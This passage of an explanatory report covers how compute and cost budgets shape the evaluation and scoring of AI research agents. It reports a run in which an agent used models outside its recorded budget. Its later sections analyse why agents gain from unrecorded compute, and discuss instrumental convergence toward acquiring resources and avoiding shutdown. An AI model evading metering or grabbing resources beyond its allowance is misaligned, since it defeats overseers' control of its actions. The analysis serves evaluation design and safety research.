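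A flat curve can make extra compute look less useful than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an apparent plateau may reflect a turn limit or a timeout rather than a real limit on what compute can do. An agent that ends its own runs after five hours also produces a flat curve beyond that point, because it never uses the hours that the designer adds.

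### Limits set by the infrastructure

The machine an agent works on imposes limits that people rarely think of as a budget. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than under the strictest setting, which enforced each task's recommended processor and memory allowance exactly.

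Part of the difference was in reliability. Under the strictest setting, the software shut down a task's container (its isolated space on the machine) if memory use exceeded the allowance, even briefly, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. Tripling the allowance cut the error rate to 2.1% without a significant change in the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

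Beyond three times the allowance, the extra resources started to make the tasks easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the agent could use methods that had not fit within the lower limits. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many Python packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution, while a model that programs the mathematics from scratch avoids this problem. Memory limits can therefore favor agents that use few resources, as a small budget does, without being listed in the published rules.

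The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Research agents train models, which takes a lot of memory, so their scores may well be at least as sensitive to memory limits. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the agents' configurations are documented and match. Several neighboring agents in PostTrainBench's ranking differ by less than that, although they did run under a common setup.

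### A placebo test of announcing the budget

An agent that knows its budget could in principle use it better. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,835 runs in which small open models repaired faulty Python programs. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters. It had up to ten turns. In each turn, it submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests the program had passed, but not which ones.

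The meter counted the tokens the model read on each call as well as those it wrote. Nabi and colleagues used trial runs to set the caps, allowing roughly enough tokens for one, two or four attempts. In the main experiment the cap was 1,532 tokens, or about two attempts. The software blocked any call it expected to exceed the cap, and it did not test a program that arrived after the tokens had run out.

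The experiment separately varied whether the cap was enforced and whether the agent was told about it. One group of runs had no cap and no mention of one, and another had a stated budget that the software never enforced. The other three groups had the same enforced cap but different prompts. One prompt stated the budget, one added nothing, and one added a placebo, a neutral sentence of about the same length saying that the task belonged to a batch of automated program-repair tests. Each group had 544 runs, four on each of 136 programs.

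| Extra sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| States the budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Neutral placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| States the budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the agent reduced the success rate by 20.0 points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per repaired program about twelvefold. The size of that saving depends heavily on the 40,000-token ceiling that the researchers set for safety on the "uncapped" runs, also without telling the agent. A quarter of those runs hit the ceiling. If each used close to 40,000 tokens, together they account for over 90% of the tokens in the uncapped group. With a ceiling of 20,000, the saving would have looked about half as large. Most of the tokens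 saved would have gone to attempts that were failing anyway, but the cap also stopped some attempts that would have succeeded.

Telling the agent its budget had no detectable benefit beyond that of adding a neutral sentence as a placebo. Under the same cap, success was 4.4 points higher with a stated budget than with no added sentence (p = 0.014), but it was 7.2 points higher with the placebo. Success was therefore 2.8 points lower with the stated budget than with the placebo, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Without the placebo runs, the 4.4-point gain would have been credited to the budget information rather than to the added sentence.

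Telling the model about its budget did not clearly help in other versions of the test either. Under the tightest cap, stating the budget lowered success by 4.2 points compared with the placebo (interval −8.1 to −0.2). With a countdown of the remaining tokens in every turn, the model succeeded in 58.0% of runs, against 58.7% with a neutral line in its place. Asking the model to plan its work, or warning it that the run would end when the budget did, also made no clear difference. The size of the cap mattered much more. On a second set of programs, success rose from 63.0% with one attempt's worth of tokens to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. In a small side test, a weaker model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 11.1% of its runs without a cap and in none of its runs with a cap.

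Nobody knows why an irrelevant sentence helped. The researchers tried only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may itself have changed the model's behavior. They still seem right that anyone testing a prompt about budgets should compare it with another sentence of the same length, rather than with no added sentence.

The finding may not carry over to research agents. A model with two attempts at a short program has hardly anything to plan and can't count its own tokens reliably, whereas an agent with ten hours and a working clock can pick a smaller dataset or a shorter training job. In the logged PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 checked the timer before it cut its training data. This is one anecdote without a control group, but it shows a way to use budget information that the repair tasks hardly allowed. A placebo experiment on research tasks with caps of several hours would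 be more informative than testing further variations on the wording.

### Budget left unspent

Research agents often stop with much of their budget left. Agents did this in PostTrainBench, where Rank and colleagues found that longer runs correlated with higher scores among agents sharing a scaffold. According to a note on the benchmark's public leaderboard, the GPT-5.5 agent was prompted to continue each time it stopped early.

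Each agent in RSIGym had a total of $2,500 to spend across five benchmarks and could check its balance at any time. The last column shows the average fraction of the gap to a perfect score that each agent closed.

| Research agent | Spent | Share of allocation | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83.3% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.8% | 43.4% |
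| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 53.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 20.8% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking. That is true of the top four agents, but across all six, the order by spending is very similar to the ranking (rank correlation 0.89). This doesn't show that spending more would have helped the agents that spent less, since there are only six agents and better researchers may find more things worth spending on. GPT-6 Sol did stop remarkably early, though. On two of its five benchmarks, it submitted a system without having completed a single test of it.

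An agent can also stop early and do well. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) gave seven agents between 40 minutes and two hours on one GPU for each of seven machine learning tasks. Six agents typically used all their time, but GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, used 50.15% on average, from 34% on image segmentation to 63% on image classification. It usually trained a few small models in parallel, combined them, and ended the session once the combination scored well. It still had the best average on three tasks and came third overall. Kampa and colleagues suspect it was saving tokens but have no direct evidence of its reasons.

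Stopping with budget left is more surprising when the agent has been told that its work isn't good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model fees for each. The agents could monitor their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One spent just over a third of the money and the other about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The original papers' authors rejected both results.

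In a third run, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the same questions and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began scaling one up. However, the software in that run restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the higher spending doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was any more likely to keep working on its own.

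Unspent budgets are weak evidence that current agents don't want more resources. An agent that leaves $2,338 of its $2,500 unspent may have stopped because it misjudged its own results, or because its training favored short sessions. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from records of people, who work far more slowly. Developers are trying to improve these habits and judgments. The best achievable score still rises with the budget, so an agent that became better at using its resources would have more reason to want them.

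An agent that stops after using a third of its budget gains nothing from exceeding the cap or making the meter under-record its use. This holds only for the resource that is left over. GPT-5.6 Sol had four days left but no money, so it could still have gained from extra money. An agent with money left may also go outside the metered services. In one RSIGym run, which Meng and colleagues stopped and excluded, Claude Opus 5 began using models outside the recorded budget shortly after it started, when it can't yet have been short of money.

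### Choosing a cap from pilot runs

A designer can choose a cap by first running a few agents on a sample of the tasks. The following procedure combines methods from the studies above.

1. Decide what the score is for. To find out what an agent can do at all, look for a budget beyond which the score barely rises. To test how well it chooses experiments under scarcity, pick a budget on the rising part of the curve. If the question is whether agents are economical, AISI describes looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Very small budgets produce few successes, and very large ones pay for attempts that have already gone wrong.

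2. Run the strongest available agents with far more of the resource than the final cap is likely to allow, and save their best result at regular intervals. If an agent stops early, restart it in some of the runs. A higher score after the restart means that the agent gave up too soon, and that its flat curve says little about the task.

3. Make sure that the cap pays for at least one complete attempt on every task, from the first line of code to a valid submission. Nabi and colleagues had to replace their original rule for setting caps because seven of eleven trial tasks could not afford even the first call to the model.

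4. Loosen memory, processor and other infrastructure limits until they no longer affect the score, then publish them. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests guaranteeing the recommended resources and shutting a task down only at three times that amount. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0 and gave every task a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. That works for tasks with a definite end. On an open-ended research task, an agent can always try another experiment, so there may be no time limit that is loose enough.

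5. Run the two or three most promising caps separately, telling the agent the real limit each time. An agent that expects ten hours may spend the first six on one training job, so its result after one hour is a poor guide to what it would do with a one-hour limit. If the wording of the announcement is itself under test, include a neutral sentence as a control.

6. Repeat each run often enough to see the difference that matters. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* and each cap gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two caps is *s*√(2/*n*). GPT-5.2's average on PostTrainBench had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so with three runs per cap a designer could not reliably detect a difference below about 4 points. Detecting 2 points would take about 12 runs per cap, or up to 3,360 H100-hours for the ten-hour cap alone. Most pilots will therefore find only large effects,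 and it is better to compare caps that differ by a factor of two or more than to fine-tune between nine hours and ten.

7. Publish the scores at several budgets along with the chosen cap, and repeat the pilot when much stronger models appear. On FrontierML, Claude Opus 5.5 was still gaining about 3 points per doubling at $200, so even the largest wallet there is too small to show the most that the model can do.

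## Turning results and spending into a score

Each run under a budget produces a result and an amount spent, which a scoring rule uses to rank agents. Reasonable rules often produce different winners from the same runs.

As an invented example, suppose that agent A scores 40 after spending $100 and 44 after spending $1,000. Agent B scores 30 and 55 at the same budgets. A third agent, C, made one cheap run that scored 10 for $5. If *s*(*x*) is the best valid score an agent has reached by the time it has spent *x*, the main rules are:

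- **Best result under a cap:** *s*(*B*), where *B* is the cap.
- **Cost to reach a target:** the smallest *x* for which *s*(*x*) is at least the target score *T*. The cost can be in hours instead of dollars.
- **Result per unit of resource:** *s*(*x*) / *x*.
- **Result minus a cost penalty:** *s*(*x*) − *λx*, where *λ* is the number of points deducted per dollar.
- **Full curve:** *s*(*x*) at every budget tested, without reducing it to one number.

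| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score under a $100 cap | 40 | 30 | 10 | A |
| Best score under a $1,000 cap | 44 | 55 | 10 | B |
| Cost to reach 40 | $100 | about $250 | not reached | A |
| Cost to reach 50 | not reached | about $630 | not reached | B |
| Points per dollar, best run | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.00 | C |
| Score minus 1 point per $100 | 39 | 45 | 9.95 | B |
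| Score minus 1 point per $50 | 38 | 35 | 9.9 | A |

B's costs to reach 40 and 50 are estimates based on the assumption that its score rises with the logarithm of spending between the two tested budgets. On that assumption, the curves of A and B cross at about $300, so A scores higher under caps from $100 to that point and B scores higher above it. If the scores rose linearly with spending instead, the curves would cross at about $530. A designer who cares about budgets in that range should run the agents there rather than interpolate.

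The full curve shows the crossing, but any summary of the curve can hide it. Averaged over the logarithm of the budget from $100 to $1,000, A scores 42.0 and B scores 42.5, which looks like a tie between two similar agents.

### Fixed caps and fixed targets

Scoring agents by their best result under a spending cap is the simplest rule to apply, because every agent gets a score and nobody has to decide how much money a point is worth. Scoring them by the cost to reach a target lets readers compare agents by ratio. An agent that reaches the target for $50 is twice as cheap as one that needs $100, whereas a score of 50 isn't necessarily twice as good as a score of 25.

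The same difference can look large under one of the two rules and small under the other. *AgentDiscover* (2026) compares its system, which uses language models to search for better programs, with four other methods on a programming contest. The system matched the contest winner's result after $22.34 of model spending, less than a third of the $72.97 that the strongest competing method needed. At the full budget, its result was 14% better than that of a competitor called CORAL (1.96 times as good as the winner's, against 1.72 times).

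The choice of rule also affects whether AI progress seems to be speeding up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design machine learning experiments. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, does the programming. Each run gets 40 H100-hours. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by human experts working under the same conditions.

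Their main measure is the compute multiplier, a version of cost to target. The target is the worse of two final scores, the model's and the expert's. The multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach that target divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert finished after 40 hours and the model matched that result after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

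The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring compute, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right because, when the curve of score against compute flattens, a small gain in score corresponds to a large reduction in the compute needed. Agent B's score, for example, less than doubles when its spending rises tenfold. It would be misleading to say that research skill doubles every three months, because only the compute needed to reach a given score changed that fast.

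A target should be within reach of most agents, but not so easy that they all meet it immediately. One way to avoid choosing it arbitrarily is to use a competitor's final result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

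This approach gives no credit for progress beyond the target. In TasteVal, a model that overtakes the expert gets the same multiplier however far ahead it finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn partly solve this by also using two AI models as reference points. They compare each new model with the reference model closest to it in release date, then convert the result into human units.

Runs that never reach the target are a more common problem. Suppose four runs in ten reach it at a cost of $50 each, and the other six fail at a cost of $100 each. The average cost of the successful runs is $50, but someone who kept trying would pay an average of $200 per success, because the ten runs cost $800 and produced four successes. Leaving out the failures would make agents that succeed rarely but quickly look cheaper than they are.

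TasteVal's multiplier counts GPU time but not the model's thinking tokens. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The model's estimated compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the range of 0.86 to 2.18 means it may not have improved at all.

### Points per dollar

Dividing the score by the cost makes sense when results add up. If one agent labels 10 images for $5 and another labels 40 for $100, buying more of the first agent's work is the better deal. Research results rarely add up. Twenty copies of C's run would also cost $100, but they would produce twenty models that each score around 10, not one that scores 200.

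The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If an untrained model scores 7.5 before the agent has spent anything, its points per dollar are infinite. The usual fix is to count only the improvement over a baseline, but then the choice of baseline can change the ranking. For example, C beats A on improvement per dollar if the baseline is 8 points but loses if it is 9.

When returns diminish, ranking runs by points per dollar usually favors the cheapest run that scores any points. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building 3D objects and scenes, reports the following figures for five of the AI models it evaluated.

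| Model | Score | Estimated cost per task | Points per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 48.56 | $0.27 | 180 |
| DeepSeek | 57.45 | $0.45 | 128 |
| Sol | 66.02 | $1.01 | 65 |
| Astra | 63.85 | $5.58 | 11 |
| Opus | 62.29 | $21.17 | 3 |

Luna scores far more points per dollar, but most users would probably pay another 74 cents for 17 more points. Sol beats Astra and Opus however users weigh score against cost, since it scored higher and cost less. These costs include only the final successful attempt at each task, so they understate the bill for a model that often has to start again.

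Ratios are more likely to mislead when a benchmark combines several tasks. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) measures how much of the money that agents spend on payments and research is wasted. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted a smaller share than Claude Opus 5.5 on both payments (2.7% against 3.6%) and research (39.2% against 48.8%). Yet Opus 5.5 wasted a smaller share of its total spending across the two tasks (20.2% against 24.4%). The percentages imply that Fable 5.2 put about 59% of its spending into research, where both agents wasted more, while Opus 5.5 put in only about 37%.

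This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are merged. Giving each task a fixed weight avoids it. With payments and research weighted equally, Fable 5.2 wastes $21.0 of every $100 and Opus 5.5 wastes $26.2.

### Penalties and the MARS reward

A cost penalty requires the designer to put a dollar value on a point. In the example, B's $1,000 run scores 15 points more than A's $100 run and costs $900 more, so it is best if a point is worth more than $60. A's $100 run is best between about $3.17 and $60, and C is best below that. A company that knows how much an improvement would earn can use that to choose *λ*. The designer of a public benchmark usually doesn't know what a point is worth, so the ranking depends partly on a guess.

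Penalties can also guide an agent's search while a cap limits the run as a whole. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, built a research agent that explores a tree of possible programs and uses a reward to decide which ones to develop further. The reward for a program is

*R* = *G* × (*t* / *L*)^*w*

where *t* is the program's running time and *L* is its time limit. *G* is its normalized score, which runs from 0 for the worst program found so far to 1 for the best. The exponent *w* is −0.07, a value the researchers took from a 2019 paper on designing neural networks for phones.

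Since *t*/*L* is at most 1, the negative exponent makes the second factor at least 1, and larger for faster programs. A program that uses the full time limit keeps its score unchanged, one that uses half gets 5% more, and one that uses a tenth gets 17% more. With *w* = +0.07, the formula would reward slower programs. At −0.07 the preference for speed is mild, so a one-hour program beats a four-hour one only if its normalized score is less than about 9% lower.

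Because *G* depends on the programs found so far, the weight given to running time relative to accuracy changes during the search. If accuracies range from 50% to 90%, doubling the running time of the best program lowers its reward as much as losing about 2 points of accuracy would. If they range only from 88% to 90%, the same doubling is equivalent to losing 0.1 points. A single very inaccurate program can therefore make the search favor speed more heavily. This is tolerable in a search heuristic but would be a serious flaw in a benchmark score.

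Chen and colleagues tested the exponent on 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from contests on the data science site Kaggle. The agent did better with *w* = −0.07 than with no penalty (*w* = 0) or with −0.15. The larger penalty led it to prefer trivial programs that ran quickly. In a related comparison, 19.5% of the programs it tried with the penalty improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. MLE-bench's own scoring doesn't use the penalty, and awards medals for results within a 24-hour cap.

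The study also includes a comparison that needs no penalty. A four-hour version of MARS won medals in 28.4% of its runs for $9.60, while an older agent, AIRA-dojo, won them in 24.4% for $39.00 over 24 hours. The full 24-hour MARS reached 43.1% for $60.50. MARS is therefore the better choice at either length, but the other 20 hours are worthwhile only if an extra percentage point is worth about $3.50.

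### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon, proposed in July 2026, is the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than an agent. METR finds it by plotting improvement against spending for both and taking the last point where the curves cross.

METR illustrated the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. It started six models from a March 2026 record with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days, counting both GPU time and model fees. It then plotted the speed-up each agent had found against the amount it had spent to get the agent's cost curve.

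METR then checked the improvements by running the agents' programs again, many of them more than 40 times. Picking the fastest of many noisy timings exaggerates progress, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions. If all 650 were equally fast and the agent timed each once, the fastest would typically look about three standard deviations faster than it really was. METR had told the agents to confirm promising versions with eight runs, but the original curves still overstated progress. All the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which put their horizons at $0. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

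The human curve required more guesswork. In interviews, two leading contributors to the speedrun estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken them about 142 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and scaled up those estimates to match the interviews. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

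The last step is to find each agent's horizon, the spending at which its curve crosses the human line. Human progress is a straight line of 1% per $2,500, while the agents' progress levels off. Opus 4.8's curve crosses the line at about $3,300, at roughly 1.3% progress. With $10,000, a human would be expected to achieve 4%, far more than any of the agents did. The six horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300, and they depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress.

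| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, but the two models swap places in the top row. A tenfold increase in the assumed cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The $14,400 figure exceeds what METR spent on any run, so using it presumably requires assuming that the agent would have found nothing more with more spending.

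METR lists several other limits. The horizon measures agents working alone, though a person working with an agent may do better than either alone. It works best when progress comes in small, regular steps. It will be shorter if other agents have already found the easy improvements, which had begun to happen on the NanoGPT speedrun. A model's earlier training on the same problem can also distort it. METR's setup was inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some changes were too closely tuned to the exact target.

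The method also works only if the curves cross. They do if agents score higher than people on small budgets but stop improving sooner, but a strong enough agent might stay ahead at every budget. TasteVal suggests that this could happen soon on some tasks. Opus 5.5 needed less GPU time than the experts to reach comparable scores, and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. If an agent is always ahead, the ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score is still well defined.

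### Cost as a separate axis

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, proposed in November that benchmarks should never mix cost into the score. In their design, a submission first has to pass a strict validity check. It then gets a quality score, and a separate meter reports dollars, tokens, steps and time. The quality score for a valid submission is

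log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base)

where *J* is the quantity of interest, such as running time, and *J*_base and *J*_ref are its values for a baseline and a good reference solution. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 50, a program that takes 25 seconds scores 2. Scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 3 count as 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate the average.

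The logarithmic score follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and successive improvements should add up, so that halving the running time twice earns twice the credit of halving it once. Using a logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the result. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total score under linear scoring and 11% under logarithmic scoring.

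They argue against a combined score mainly because it ends up ranking models by cost. On ALE-Bench, a score combining quality and cost correlated negatively (−0.35) with the human contest rating among newer models. They also varied *λ*, which in their version is how many folds of quality one fold of cost is worth. As *λ* rose from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs in the ranking changed places.

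Dong and colleagues would still let someone call one agent better value than another, provided they state the values of *λ* for which this holds. In the invented example, B's $1,000 run scores 1.375 times as much as A's $100 run and costs 10 times as much, so B leads if *λ* is below log 1.375 / log 10, or about 0.14. A leads between 0.14 and 0.46, and C leads above that.

Points per dollar is the special case where *λ* is 1, which explains why C wins so easily. The MARS reward has the same form, but uses time instead of money and sets *λ* to 0.07. This value is far below the range where the ALE-Bench rankings were so unstable, so the ALE-Bench results are strong evidence against points per dollar but only weak evidence against a small penalty.

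The usefulness of a separate cost axis depends on which costs it counts. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories, plots scores against the cost of the agent being tested and lists about $55 for its supporting agents separately. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents work on AI development tasks such as training models, reports the agents' model fees but leaves out GPU costs, so an agent that replaced careful thought with brute-force training would look cheap.

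Plotting quality against cost shows which agents produce worse results than another at a higher cost, but not whether any agent is worth its price. The expenditure horizon compares that price with the cost of human work, which is often what a lab wants to know, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate. METR published the agents' curves along with the horizons, so a reader who doubts the $2,500 estimate can substitute another figure.

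### Choosing a rule

A public ranking of research agents should usually use the best result within a budget cap as its main score and list the cost in the next column. It should report results at two or three caps so that readers can see whether the agents' order changes with the budget. To track efficiency over time, a designer should use the cost of reaching a fixed target, including the money spent on failed runs.

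Points per dollar suits large volumes of interchangeable work that all meets a minimum standard, but it is a poor way to rank research. Subtracting a penalty for spending suits someone who can put a dollar value on improvement, or an agent dividing a fixed budget among its own experiments. Each rule also gives agents different reasons to spend, save or hide what they use, and these incentives matter more once developers train agents on the score.

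The expenditure horizon is the relevant measure for deciding whether to hire people or run agents, unless the agent is always ahead, in which case it is the ratio of costs at a fixed score. Forecasting needs the most data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the ideal evidence on automated AI research as the returns to spending on agents, on people and on the two working together. This requires three full curves for each problem. METR's NanoGPT study spent more than $10,000 on agent runs and produced two.

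## Does a budget remove the incentive to acquire resources?

If the software refuses all work after ten GPU-hours, an agent gains nothing by obtaining an eleventh. A compute-normalized score seems to have much the same effect, because it deducts points for every hour used. But both methods remove the incentive only for resources that the agent can't use without the budget counting them. Most of the disagreement about budgets is over how many resources an agent can use uncounted.

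### The argument from bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case that limits remove the incentive, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler was answering writers who expected advanced AI to accumulate power and resources whatever its goal. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a book or designing a chip. A typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Stockpiling resources would only make it worse at this, because it would take time and computing away from the task.

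The argument applies to capable systems as well as weak ones. Resources for later use help an agent whose goals concern the future, but many tasks don't involve such goals. Google's translation system, for example, only has to translate the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version would have no more reason to acquire a second data center.

Drexler adds that developers can penalize a system for the resources it uses and for side effects outside its task. Optimizing the system more strongly then reduces both, much as optimizing a car for racing leaves no room for passengers. The penalty doesn't have to match the market price of computing, so developers can set it as high as they need. They also control what enters and leaves the system, and even a very intelligent system can't use information or hardware that it can't reach.

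A ten-hour post-training run looks like a good example of a bounded task. The agent has one model, one deadline and one submission, so using the ninth hour to rent a GPU for the following month would only hurt its score.

Drexler concludes that *longer-term* subgoals waste resources in a bounded task, but extra GPU-hours inside the run are not longer-term. Drexler also retells an observation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A chess game is about as bounded as a task can be, so only the expense or inaccessibility of the extra machinery prevents the takeover. For research agents, then, Drexler's case depends on charging the agent for every resource it uses and blocking access to everything outside the boundary.

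*Reframing Superintelligence* predates research agents built from language models. In a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the general picture still fit reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from what the original work anticipated. Research agents fit the picture less well than translation systems do, because they write and run their own programs, often with internet access, which makes their boundary much harder to draw.

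### The reply from instrumental convergence

Drexler was answering writers who hold that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is acquiring resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would have a reason to break into other computers because it would play better with more computing power.

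In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) doubted that operating-system barriers would keep a capable system from changing its own code, because the system would treat them "as problems to solve". The same reasoning applies to budgets. A rule that blocks one way to a better score does not reduce the value of that score or of any other way to reach it.

Limiting the goal itself doesn't necessarily help either. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, because each check would make it slightly more confident that there are 32. A research agent with a target score has the same incentive. Its measurements are noisy, so it could always run another test to be a little surer that it has reached the target.

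Bostrom's paperclip agent, however, keeps acquiring resources only if doing so sacrifices nothing that matters to it and nothing else it could do is worth more. Bostrom also accepts that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may not find it worth the effort. This is close to Drexler's view that charging an agent for resources removes its motive to acquire them. The two differ mainly on whether the charge will apply to every resource.

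Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They studied Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a choice of three, and the agent will stay in whichever room it picks. If four different rewards are assigned to the rooms at random, the largest will be behind the second door three quarters of the time. The theorems generalize this to environments with certain symmetries, where the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. It also usually avoids shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state.

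Extra compute gives an agent more options. An agent with 20 GPU-hours can do everything that an agent with 10 can, by leaving half of them idle, and other things as well. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents accumulate resources if they value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

Others have tried to fill this gap or questioned whether it can be filled. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that their result depends on a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how each region's resources develop. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gave an imaginary agent randomly selected desires and found that rationality biases it toward certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance. In Tarsney's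 reading, Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among them. Tarsney thinks the original claim contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals.

This dispute matters less for research agents than for AI in general, because the designer wrote the benchmark's score and the goal it sets is therefore known. One only has to ask whether more compute raises that score, and by how much, instead of averaging over all the goals an agent might have.

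### The shadow price of a binding cap

Suppose the best score an agent can reach with *C* GPU-hours is

*S*(*C*) = *a* + *b* ln *C*

where ln is the natural logarithm, *a* is the score after one GPU-hour and *b* sets how steeply the score rises. Each doubling of compute adds *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. This is the logarithmic pattern that AISI found on cybersecurity tasks.

The slope of the curve is *b*/*C*, which is positive everywhere. An agent with a cap of *B* therefore does best to use all of it, and reaches *a* + *b* ln *B*. Differentiating this with respect to *B* gives the shadow price:

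*dS*/*dB* = *b*/*B*

The cap stops the agent from using more recorded hours. But when the agent reaches the cap, another GPU-hour would still be worth about *b*/*B* points, whether or not it is recorded.

With *b* = 5 and *B* = 10 GPU-hours, the shadow price is half a point per GPU-hour. Ten unrecorded hours would raise the total from 10 to 20 and add 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 points. Multiplying ten hours by the shadow price would overestimate the gain at 5 points, because each additional hour adds less than the one before.

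A slope of 5 is realistic. If the budget is measured in dollars instead of GPU-hours, the FrontierML results imply a *b* of about 4.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.4 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the stronger agent had roughly three times as much to gain from an unrecorded dollar.

Raising the budget weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With *B* = 100, ten unrecorded hours add only 0.5 points, but an agent that finds a way to double its compute still gains 3.5 points at any budget. A larger budget therefore makes little difference to the gain from extra compute that grows in proportion to it, though it does shrink the gain from a small, fixed amount, such as a few untimed minutes at the start of each job.

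The same shadow price also rewards honest work. An agent that rewrites its training code to get 50% more out of each hour gains 5 ln 1.5, or about 2 points, the same as it would gain from five unrecorded hours. A cap therefore pushes agents toward whatever yields more effective compute for the least effort, which will often be better code rather than gaming. The risk of gaming is greatest when the easy improvements are gone and an unguarded resource is still available.

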